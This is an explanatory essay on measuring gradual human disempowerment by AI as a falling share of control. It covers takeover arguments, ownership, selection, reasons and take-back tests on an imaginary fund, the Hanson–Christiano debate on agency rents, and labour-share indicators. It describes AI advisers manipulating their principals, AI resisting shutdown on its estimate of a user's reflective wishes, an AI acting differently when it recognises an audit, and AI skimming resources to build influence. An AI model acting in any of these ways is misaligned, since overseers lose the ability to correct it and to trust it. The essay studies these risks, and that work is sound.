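# Measuring human disempowerment by AI as a declining share of control

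## Control as a quantity instead of an event

The share of control is the fraction of some total, such as wealth, decisions or influence, that humans direct. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want to measure it because it could fall slowly, as people hand over one task after another, without any moment at which AI "takes over". Most earlier writing on AI risk is about such a moment.

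### Takeover as an all-or-nothing event

In a takeover, AI systems seize power from humanity. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales lays out the usual argument that this could happen. Some future systems may pursue goals of their own. Money, technology and political influence help with nearly any goal, so such systems would have reason to acquire more of them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that their goals include respect for human welfare. If these systems outnumber people, outperform them at many tasks and already run parts of the economy and the armed forces, a bid for power might succeed. Bales considers the evidence for the stronger premises speculative and the likelihood of takeover unsettled.

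Success in these arguments usually means a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this standard definition and makes it stricter by requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by an opponent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead required depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be harder to achieve than destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the term to states, using it for the military superiority that a country might hope to gain by building superintelligence first, a strategy the paper opposes.

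An actor either has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can dominate all the others, or lacks one. If no actor has one, the concept does not distinguish a world where AI systems direct 30% of investment, hiring and lawmaking from one where they direct 70%, or from one where thousands of competing AI systems direct 99%. So the absence of a dominant actor does not show that humans are in charge.

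Several recent works try to describe this middle ground. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an "erosion of control", in which companies replace human managers with AI because holding back would put them at an immediate disadvantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction or the collapse of civilisation, since people could lose their influence for good and still be alive and prosperous. The forum post *Partial value takeover without world takeover* raises the possibility that AI will change what people value well before it could conquer anything.

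### The share as a fraction

The basic formula is simple:

share of control = amount that humans direct ÷ total amount

The difficulty in measuring control as a share is choosing the total. Take an imaginary town with assets worth $100 million. People decide how to use $80 million, and AI systems manage the rest. On an ordinary day, people make 10,000 of the town's 50,000 economic decisions, such as loan approvals and delivery routes, and AI systems make the others. Over a year, ten outcomes matter a great deal to the residents, including whether the hospital stays open and how fast rents rise. Five of these outcomes would have been different if the residents had wanted something different.

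| What the total counts | Total | Human-directed part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $100 million | $80 million | 0.8 |
| Decisions | 50,000 a day | 10,000 a day | 0.2 |
| Influence over outcomes | 10 outcomes | 5 outcomes | 0.5 |

Humans direct four fifths of the same town measured by wealth, one fifth measured by decisions, and half measured by outcomes. All three figures are correct, but each has a weakness. The wealth figure leaves out the advice people act on when they use their $80 million. The count of decisions gives a delivery route the same weight as a hospital closure. The outcome figure is closest to what most people mean by control, but it depends on what would have happened if people had wanted something else, which nobody can observe directly.

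Control that humans lack does not always belong to AI. Suppose humans directed five of ten outcomes, AI systems directed two, and chance events, such as a flood or a financial crisis abroad, settled three. The human share is 0.5 of all outcomes, but about 0.71 of the seven that humans or AI directed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) stresses that people can also lose control because AI disrupts the things they rely on, even if no AI system gains control of anything. Measuring only how much control AI has gained would miss this kind of loss.

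The human share can fall because the amount people direct shrinks or because the total grows. If an AI-run company builds a data centre worth $100 million in the town, people still direct $80 million, but the total rises from $100 million to $200 million and their share of wealth drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Much of the later work on measurement starts from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could lose their influence permanently even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system ever plots to seize power. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). The argument consists of six claims:

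1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also supply labour and thought that the systems cannot do without.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
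4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Misalignment in one system makes it worse in others. A company can use its wealth to influence regulation, and favourable regulation then brings it more wealth.
6. If the drift goes far enough, humans end up disempowered, which means that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme they might be unable to feed or protect themselves.

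The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than voting and shopping. If those were the only reasons institutions served people, good laws might preserve human influence after AI had taken over most work. But states have also had to collect taxes from their citizens, recruit soldiers from among them and persuade officials to carry out orders, which gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. The best evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer is the "rentier state", a country that lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tends to answer less to its citizens. The comparison supports the mechanism, but even an oil state needs human police and clerks. No state has ever run without them, so we cannot infer from history how such a state would treat its people.

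One objection is that a healthy institution could rescue a failing one. If wages disappear, for instance, governments could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Another objection is that people would notice the decline and stop it. The reply is that firms and countries that insist on human decision-makers may fall behind competitors that do not. These replies explain why a rescue would be hard but don't show that it would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is still possible.

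The argument implies that the human share of control will fall, but not how fast, which is one reason the paper calls for indicators of human influence in each system. It also distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose some of their share of control, as in the town with the new data centre, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

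*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is an earlier source for this idea. Christiano doubted that catastrophe would come as a surprise attack by one powerful machine. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes. It helps less with what those numbers stand for, such as useful products or actual safety. As machines do more of society's reasoning, the numbers improve and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. People may well grow richer for a while, and there may be no particular point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

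One of Christiano's examples poses a problem for measuring control. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the proceeds to change the world, but advisers manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect. The human share of control would look close to 1 if measured by ownership, even though the investors would control very little.

The essay also describes a sudden stage, so a slow decline in control and an abrupt loss of it can occur in the same scenario. Some AI systems may seek influence, and these will behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then trigger such a failure.

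One objection to measuring humans' share of control is that intermediate values may not last. People who still controlled fairly reliable AI could use it to regain what they had lost, while people who could no longer reverse the decline would keep losing control. The share would then pass quickly through 0.5 in either direction. But an intermediate value could last a long time if AI systems ran some countries and humans ran others. Even if the objection is right, a reading of 0.7 and falling would be useful because people could still act on it.

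### Power over others and power to achieve one's ends

Whether a falling share of control means that people are losing power depends on what "power" means, and Bales distinguishes two meanings. Power over others is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to achieve one's ends is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, and Bales is most concerned with one part of it, the capacity to build a flourishing life.

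Power over others does not always harm them. A good basketball coach has power over the team, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power over others domination, which always requires someone who is dominated. Power to achieve one's ends can grow without anyone being dominated. A researcher who cures cancer can do more with the wealth it brings, and the patients can do more as well.

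Bales uses the distinction to expose a gap in the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. One party's gain is another's loss only when the power is power over others. The reason to expect AI systems to seek power is that resources help them achieve their goals, and this concerns the power to achieve one's goals, as in the cancer researcher's case. Anyone making the argument must also show that AI systems would use their abilities to dominate people, or would take resources that people need.

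If humans and AI systems together direct everything, each percentage point of control that AI gains is one that humans lose. A share can therefore represent power over others, at least roughly, when two parties want to settle the same question or use the same resource. It is inexact because directing 70% of the world's factories is different from directing the world's people, and because a share doesn't measure whether power is legitimate.

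The human share of control does not measure people's power to achieve their ends. If an AI-run laboratory cures cancer and grows rich from it, the human share of wealth falls while people's ability to live long lives rises. Chin and colleagues define control as this kind of power, the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Two neighbours can both be fully in control in that sense, so they are not dividing a fixed total.

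Bales describes a case in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing civilisation there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. The human share of resources is almost zero, although people on Earth may live as well as anyone ever has. Bales calls humanity largely "disenfranchised" in this case, because it has no say in the broad course of civilisation, but leaves somewhat open whether it is also disempowered.

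### What a measure has to settle

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) found no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making and proposed some of their own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly states that gradual disempowerment in armed forces still lacks a clear formal definition.

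Anyone who measures the human share of control has to decide who counts as directing an action. The answer is unclear when a manager signs a contract that an AI system chose, drafted and recommended, or when an AI system does exactly what its owner wants. "Humans" is an unclear category too. Chin and colleagues note that one group can be in control of a situation in which another group has lost it, so a high human share might belong to a handful of people.

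A measure of the share of control has to specify what the total contains. In the imaginary town, this choice alone moved the result from 0.2 to 0.8. A measure that covers several domains also needs a rule for combining them. Bales avoids describing power as zero-sum partly because that would mean converting every gain and loss into a common unit. A single figure for wealth, laws and weapons needs either such a unit or an argument that it can do without one.

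The same share can give different amounts of influence. A party with 30% of the seats in a parliament may decide every close vote or none, depending on how the other 70% divide.

Finally, a measure should help show where danger begins. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 might be a harmless convenience, while an equal fall from a lower starting point might remove the last chance of recovery. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux emphasizes the trend, since thousands of individually sensible delegations can add up to a situation in which no human decides anything. But a trend warns people only if they know roughly how far the share can safely fall, and Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such thresholds among the open research questions.

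## Whether resources run by an obedient AI count as human-controlled

A shopkeeper who chooses the stock directs the shop, and an AI system that steals money for its own purposes directs that money. It is harder to say who directs a resource when it is run by an AI system that does what its owner wants. AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal, the party it acts for (here the owner), wants. If intent-aligned systems came to run most of the economy, the human share of control could be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on whether resources delegated to them count as human-controlled.

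### Four tests on one fund

Imagine an investment fund worth $100 million that belongs entirely to human investors. Each day it considers 1,000 trades. An AI system picks 950 of them and human staff pick 50. The staff also review the AI's picks, and on a typical day they approve 940 and refuse ten.

Under the ownership test, humans control whatever they hold legal title to. The investors own the whole fund, so the human share is 1.

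Under the selection test, control belongs to whoever selects the action. The staff pick 50 of the 1,000 trades, so their share of control is 0.05. If refusals also count as selections, the share is 0.06, and if approvals count too, it is 1. The test gives no clear answer until someone decides whether approving a trade counts as selecting it.

Under the reasons test, humans control a resource if its use follows their reasons, so that different reasons would have led to a different use. An auditor could check this by running a copy of the AI system with new instructions, such as a ban on tobacco shares or a lower limit on risk. If holdings worth $80 million changed as the instructions required, but another $20 million that should have changed did not, the human share would be 0.8. The test is easier to apply to software than to a town or a government, which auditors cannot rerun, but a system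 that recognised the audit might behave differently during it.

Under the take-back test, humans control what they could recover. If the staff could sell $60 million of the holdings without the AI's help, but the other $40 million is in contracts so intricate that only the AI could unwind them, the human share is 0.6.

| Test | What counts as human-controlled | Human share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
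| Ownership | Assets that people legally own | 1.0 |
| Selection | Trades that people pick | 0.05 |
| Reasons | Assets whose use follows people's reasons | 0.8 |
| Take-back | Assets that people could recover | 0.6 |

As the AI system got better at following instructions, the reasons figure would rise, but the selection figure would fall because the staff would have less need to pick trades themselves.

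### Ownership and control

Owners began losing control of companies long before AI. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, observed that people could control industrial wealth while owning very little of it. He classified the 200 largest American corporations by type of control. At one extreme, the people in control owned the whole company. In between, they held control through a majority of the shares, a legal device such as a chain of holding companies, or a minority stake. At the other extreme, under management control, shareholders were so scattered that the managers ran the company themselves.

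Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle developed the argument in their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which concluded that the largest American companies no longer had dominant owners. Later researchers have challenged this conclusion. The legal scholars Cheffins and Bank found that American public companies have never followed a single pattern, but they still consider the separation of ownership and control a suitable starting point for analysis.

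The fund's investors are in much the same position as scattered shareholders who lost control to corporate managers. That shift moved control from some humans to others, so humans' total share stayed the same. If an AI system takes the managers' place, that share falls. Legal title still has some value, because it lets the investors sue, sell or change managers. But those rights help only while somebody can enforce them against whoever runs the fund, so ownership is best treated as one piece of evidence about whether people could take the money back.

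### Tracking and tracing

The reasons test comes from a debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners want such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", so that people control decisions to use lethal force and are morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the phrase. They argue that control doesn't require a human to take part in each decision. A commander who sent out a weapon hours earlier, knowing how it would behave, may have a great deal of control, while an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little, despite taking part.

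Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions that a system must meet to count as under human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and that it would still do so if the reasons or facts were different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A fund run by an AI can have the same flaw. If the investors want safe companies and the AI buys large ones, nobody will notice the error until a large company turns out to be unsafe.

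The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met, because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

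Tracking suits a fractional measure. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which later applied the theory to cars, treats tracking as a matter of degree, with control depending more on how well a system's behaviour fits human reasons than on who physically operates it. Tracing is harder to turn into a fraction because one well-informed engineer could satisfy it for a system that manages a trillion dollars.

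The theory also leaves open whose reasons count. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under meaningful human control when it follows the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its operator's, even if those reasons are bad. If the fund's AI favoured companies that its developer liked, the investors would have lost control to other people, so the human share of control would be unchanged.

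Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the reasons for and against several options may not single out any of them as best, which creates difficulties for both tracking and tracing. Suppose that on half of its trades the AI finds several shares that suit the investors equally well. It could choose whichever of them benefited its developer, or itself, and still pass the reasons test every time. Over thousands of trades, these choices could affect where a lot of money goes.

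### Depending on another's goodwill

The take-back test draws on an older idea about freedom. In ancient Rome, a slave whose master never interfered was still a slave. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a modern theory on this idea, in which a person is free only if nobody dominates them. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he describes domination as another agent's power to interfere in a person's choices more or less at will, whether or not the agent ever uses it. One example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to, so that the worker can speak only with the employer's permission.

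Protection from this power need not be absolute. Pettit's standard is that people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms are sometimes enough to meet this standard. The theory also allows for degrees of domination.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to AI systems much more intelligent than people. Sparrow compares such a system to a government. A government has to justify its actions to its citizens, but they are free only because they could overthrow it if its reasons did not convince them. People could not overthrow an AI system that was able to defeat every attempt to limit its power, so they would depend on its goodwill even if it always consulted humanity and did what humanity wanted. Sparrow grants that humans might stay free if the system's design made acting against them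 impossible, but doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence.

For the fund, this means the number of trades the AI picks matters less than what the investors could do if it stopped obeying. If they could withdraw all their money tomorrow, the AI would not dominate them even if it chose every trade. But it might dominate them by choosing only a few trades that locked up their savings.

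Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that some domination might be welcome. Luck imagines humanity growing decadent and deciding to attack alien civilisations before they become a threat. Only an AI that could overrule people would prevent the atrocity. Similarly, most people think parents should have power over their children that the children cannot check. Luck agrees with Sparrow that humans would be less free under such an AI, but disputes that this would necessarily be bad. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a higher human share of control is always better, but not a reason to count the AI's resources as human-controlled.

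### The case for counting obedient AI as human control

Chin and colleagues distinguish an entity, which sets goals, from a system, which the entity uses to achieve them. The Apollo programme, for example, employed as many as 400,000 workers at its height, yet it makes sense to say that the United States decided to land on the Moon and did so. On this view, an AI system could carry out every step of a plan and leave its owner in control, just as a thermostat can determine when an office's heating turns on without taking control of the office.

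Their account requires that the entity be able to keep setting goals and to change them. It also needs a working loop in which it observes what is happening, decides what to do and acts, and enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the different parts of the system must also fit together. A delivery company, for example, controls its deliveries only if its drivers' goals match its own. Investors who could choose the fund's aims in January but not revise them in June would have lost part of their control, however faithfully the AI pursued the January aims.

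Chin and colleagues also don't count people as controlling outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise. An investor whose instructions always match what the AI would have done without them therefore doesn't control the result. This is why the reasons test depends on what happens when the instructions change.

On this account, control exists at several levels, and people can lose it at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. The staff may no longer understand individual trades while the investors still decide how much risk to take and which industries to avoid. This is probably the best argument for counting resources run by an obedient AI as human-controlled. If only the actions people choose themselves counted, an owner who switched from a mediocre human broker to an excellent AI would appear to lose nearly all control, even though the portfolio followed the owner's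 wishes more closely than before.

The account also distinguishes three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. Success at one scale does not guarantee success at another. Thousands of funds might each obey their investors' wishes to limit losses by selling when prices fall. Together they could cause a crash that nobody wanted or could stop. Adding up the individual shares of control would give a total near 1, even though no group of humans controlled the market.

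### The case against

People who approve an AI's decisions may have little control over them. A staff member who reviews 950 trades in an eight-hour day has about 30 seconds for each. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes the requirement that a human take part in a decision as far too loose. Operators lack time and information, the system's presentation of results can bias them, and people tend to accept what an automated system proposes. But a 99% approval rate doesn't prove that staff are rubber-stamping, since careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything from an excellent system. A better test would be to insert bad trades among the AI's proposals and count how many the staff catch.

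Persuasion is a more serious problem because it can defeat all four tests. In Christiano's essay, advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money is changing the world. The investors own their assets, approve each decision, and could withdraw their money, though they see no reason to. Their portfolios also follow their reasons, but the advisers have shaped those reasons. Pettit's definition helps here because it counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, just as it counts removing them. An AI that controls which options people see could have a similar effect without lying. Christiano also notes that an AI whose goal is to do whatever a certain person wants gives its rivals a reason to change what that person wants.

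Principals may also be unable to judge the result. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a fictional manager who rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system that is biased against Black women. Herbert formally made the decision, but many such systems make recommendations that nobody can explain, and a manager who follows one cannot explain the decision either.

Christiano and the researcher Wei Dai debated a version of this problem online. Christiano suggested that people with aligned AI could match whatever an unaligned AI did to gain influence. Dai doubted that their AI could do this while remaining corrigible, meaning that its user can correct it or shut it down. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Dai compared the user to a chess player who can keep up with a superhuman opponent only by letting a machine choose every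 move.

Christiano replied that the user would not have to choose the strategy and could give an instruction as broad as making money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to have narrow wishes in mind, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday, when arguing that the AI would be safe, but much broader ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

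Christiano then said that the AI should follow people's preferences on reflection, which are roughly what they would want after thinking it through. People often cannot tell whether they are in control, so even their wish to remain in control has to be interpreted as a preference on reflection. Dai worried that an AI might resist being switched off if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the user would want it to keep running on reflection. Christiano agreed that following someone's preferences on reflection is different from being corrigible, and suggested that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a precaution. Dai pointed out that the AI would also have to learn how a person reflects, and could get this wrong. The exchange did not settle how an AI could reliably follow these preferences and also remain corrigible.

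An investor might panic and order the AI running a fund to sell everything. If the AI refuses because the investor would hold on if calmer, it may be following the investor's considered reasons, but the investor cannot get the money back. An observer can check whether the sale went through but not what the investor would have thought after a month's reflection, so a measure based only on considered preferences would depend on the AI's own estimate of them.

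A cautious measure would therefore count delegated resources as human-controlled only if they pass both the reasons test and the take-back test. In the fund, people could recover $60 million, of which at most $20 million is managed without regard to their reasons. Between $40 million and $60 million therefore passes both tests, so the human share is 0.4 to 0.6. That is well below the ownership figure and far above the selection figure, but it is still too high if someone has manipulated the investors.

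### Agency rents and the dispute over their size

An agent that mostly obeys may still keep something for itself. An agency rent is the extra gain an agent can make because its principal cannot see everything it knows and does. A human fund manager might take it as higher pay or an easier job, and an AI system might take it as more computing power. The rent is the part of the delegated resources that goes to the agent, so it should not count toward the human share.

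In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this concept to criticise Christiano's account of a gradual loss of control. He argued that the scenario would require rents and related losses to grow so large that using AI left people disastrously worse off. A more natural expectation is that rents grow in proportion to the work. If agents do twice as much, their principals get about twice as much value and lose about twice as much to the agents.

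Hanson also appealed to a large body of economic research on principals and agents. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of their information and actions, when results are noisier, and when agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse. They usually model agents as perfectly rational, and the resulting rents are still modest. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help managing a kingdom. It is far from obvious that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off.

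Christiano answered that the standard models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that a principal who cannot follow the agent's reasoning is much like one who lacks the agent's information, and economists agree that hidden information causes problems. Hanson replied that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and these do not show huge additional rents. In Christiano's revised example, the young ruler suffers when the neighbouring kingdom gets much smarter advisers, because keeping up with the neighbour means deferring more and more to advisers at home.

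Christiano's main reply was that ordinary rents would be enough for the scenario. They would make AI systems richer as a group, and humans would have a competitor for the first time. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would still lose something, because they care about their "fraction of influence over the future" as well as their wealth.

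For example, suppose the fund grows by 10% a year, and each year the AI moves 1% of the investors' money into its own account, which grows at the same rate. After 20 years the investors have about $550 million, more than five times what they started with. The AI has about $122 million, and the investors' share of the total has fallen from 1 to 0.82. Their share would fall below one half after 69 years. In general, if an agent takes a fraction *r* of its principal's assets each year and both accounts grow equally fast, the principal's share after *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

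This supports Christiano's claim that modest rents are enough, but only if the AI can save. An AI accumulates nothing if its owner switches it off after each job or an auditor empties its accounts every year. Hanson could also fairly object that the original essay seemed to describe people losing more than their relative position, since it mentioned manipulation, extortion and theft.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined which side the economic research supported. They concluded that it was compatible with AI systems earning some rents, but could not show whether those systems would use the proceeds to gain lasting influence or to fight humans. Economists study how much an agent can extract, and their models don't cover a worker who buys a gun with their wages and later shoots the employer. Carlier and Davidson also found that the models were fragile, because small changes in the assumptions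 led to different conclusions. After a long search that included asking specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, a reply to Hanson, the researcher Stuart Armstrong points to rulers who were deposed by their own advisers, an agency failure that economists rarely include in their models. One response was that such cases would count against Hanson only if advisers overthrew child rulers more often than adult ones. Carlier and Davidson think it is reasonable to assume that contracts are enforceable while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce them, but not if AI becomes too powerful for human institutions to punish.

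There is a little experimental evidence that AI agents depart from their principals' aims. In a 2023 study, Phelps and Ranson gave an online shopping task to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both overrode the aims of their principal, the customer. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, so the control the customer lost did not necessarily go to the AI. Some of it may go to the company that trained the agent.

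In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how users weigh decision quality against saved effort. People who accept slightly worse decisions to avoid checking them give their agents more opportunity to collect rents. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and to fall when many similar agents compete for the work. In the imaginary fund, the investors could probably keep rents low on the $60 million of ordinary holdings by inviting rival systems to bid for the job. The current AI could collect more rents on the $40 million in contracts that only it understands, because a rival could not easily take them over.

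## Indicators proposed for the economy, culture and government

Nobody can rerun a national economy with new instructions to test whether it still follows people's reasons, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurable proxies for the human share of control. They cite labour's share of income as a sign of how much the economy needs people. They would also track AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the fraction of corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI spends without supervision. For culture, they propose measuring the share of widely consumed content that AI produces and the extent of relationships between people and AI. For government, they propose tracking the complexity of legislation, AI's role in law and security, and whether votes still change outcomes.

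### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of a country's income that people receive for working rather than for owning companies, land or buildings. It has a longer official record than any other proxy. Employers pay for work because they need it, so the share should fall if AI takes over most jobs. Companies and states would then have less reason to look after people.

Two official measures of labour's share of the US economy are at record lows. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (all income earned from production, in theory equal to GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity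 and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share at 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947. Both figures are well below the 60% or so that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

Much of the gap comes from how self-employed people's income is counted. A self-employed plumber's income is partly a wage for the plumber's own work and partly a return on the van and tools. The 49.6% figure counts none of this income as pay, because the plumber is not an employee, but still includes it in total income. In a country that earns $100, of which employees receive $50, self-employed people $10 and owners $40, employees' pay is 50% of income. If $7 of the self-employed income is a wage, labour's share is 57%.

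The Bureau's measure credits the self-employed with wages, as WSWS (2026) notes, and covers only businesses. It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households. The household sector includes the value of living in a home one owns, which adds to GDP but generates hardly any wages. The figure of about 60% comes from the Penn World Table, an academic database that covers the whole economy and also estimates what the self-employed earn from their work. FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* (2026) reproduces the database's US series, which starts at 62.8% in 1950 and ends in 2023.

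| Measure | Whose work counts | Part of the economy | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay as a share of gross domestic income | Employees | All of it | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics labour share | Employees and self-employed | Nonfarm businesses, about 76% of GDP | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Penn World Table labour share | Employees and self-employed | All of it | Around 60% |

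Much of the ten-percentage-point fall between the top and bottom rows is due to the change of definition.

Revisions can also mislead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported a record low, but the government revised its national accounts in September, and the index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) now implies about 53.4% for that quarter. This is why 53.0% could be a new record low three months after the Bureau had published a lower number.

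Most of the long decline in labour's share came before today's AI. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and the FRED index implies about 56.5% for 2017. About two thirds of the fall since 2000 had therefore happened by 2017, years before companies could use chatbots for office work. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001, after decades at between 60% and 65%. AI may have contributed to the latest part of the fall, but the share alone can't show how much.

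Workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in nonfarm businesses rose 1.0% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1%. This looks like relative disempowerment, although much of the income that didn't go to workers went to human shareholders.

Labour's share of income is a reasonable guide to how much the economy needs human work, but a poor guide to how much of the economy people direct, which is its main weakness as a proxy for human control. If a factory owner replaces every worker with a robot, labour's share of the factory's income drops to zero, but a person still owns the factory and may still run it. Conversely, a company could pay its managers generously to approve whatever an AI system proposes, and labour's share would stay high.

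### AI's earnings, decisions and spending

National accounts divide income between labour and capital, with no separate category for AI. Suppose a law firm replaces ten clerks, who together earn $1 million a year, with an AI service that costs $200,000 a year. The clerks lose $1 million in wages, the firm's profit rises by $800,000, and the AI company divides its $200,000 among its own staff, suppliers and owners. The accounts don't show that an AI system now does the work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest treating AI as a category apart from labour and capital, which would make the change visible.

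Measuring AI's share of GDP requires a way to value AI's work. If an AI service sells for $200,000 and replaces work that would have cost $1 million, statisticians could use either figure. Prices are easier to observe, but competition might halve the price next year, and AI's share of GDP could then shrink while it did more work. Using the cost of the replaced work avoids this problem, but statisticians would have to guess what people would have charged, which is hard for work that people never did. Neither figure shows who directs the AI, so an obedient system that produced half of GDP would get the same score as an equally productive one that ignored its owners.

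The fraction of corporate decisions made mainly by AI comes closer to measuring control. An auditor could sample 500 decisions from a company's records and check who proposed the options, who chose between them and whether anyone changed the result. But whether AI "mainly" made a decision depends on whether approving a choice counts as making it, as in the example of the imaginary investment fund. The auditor also needs a way to weight decisions, which the count in the imaginary town lacked. A survey of managers would be unreliable because companies may exaggerate their use of AI to investors and play it down in court.

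Unsupervised spending is easier to define, because each purchase has a price and a payment company could record whether a person approved it. But people can control spending they don't supervise. Suppose one family tells an AI agent to keep the fridge stocked for less than $150 a week and cancels the arrangement when it gets tired of the food. Another family taps "approve" on every order without looking. Only the first family's groceries would count as unsupervised spending, although that family has more say over what it eats. Totals can also count the same money many times as it passes between agents, a problem that trading volume shares.

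### Content and relationships

If most of what people read, watch and listen to came from AI, people would have less influence over the ideas they grow up with. A measure of AI's share of culture has to weight content by its audience, because a million AI-written web pages that nobody visits have little effect on culture. It also has to attribute each item to people or AI, which gets harder as they work together. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches. If a politician picks the topic and the position and an AI system supplies the sentences, the speech could reasonably count as human, as AI-made, or as half of each.

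Authorship can also be a poor measure of human control. A letter written entirely by AI may express its sender's view exactly, and a song would count as human-made even if the songwriter wrote whatever a recommendation algorithm promotes.

At least one recent study has measured the extent of relationships between people and AI. In a sample of conversations with its assistant Claude, Anthropic found signs of severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 and of mild attachment in about 1 in 150. Attachment counted as severe if, for example, users said they no longer knew who they were without the AI. In the moderate and severe cases, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner.

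These rates probably understate how common such relationships are, because people use Claude largely for work, and companion apps presumably attract more people who want company. The rates also count conversations instead of people. More importantly, a relationship reduces someone's control only if it changes what they believe or do. Someone may find comfort in an AI companion and still make every decision alone. People may also give up control without any attachment, for example by following an AI system's financial advice exactly.

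### Laws, security and votes

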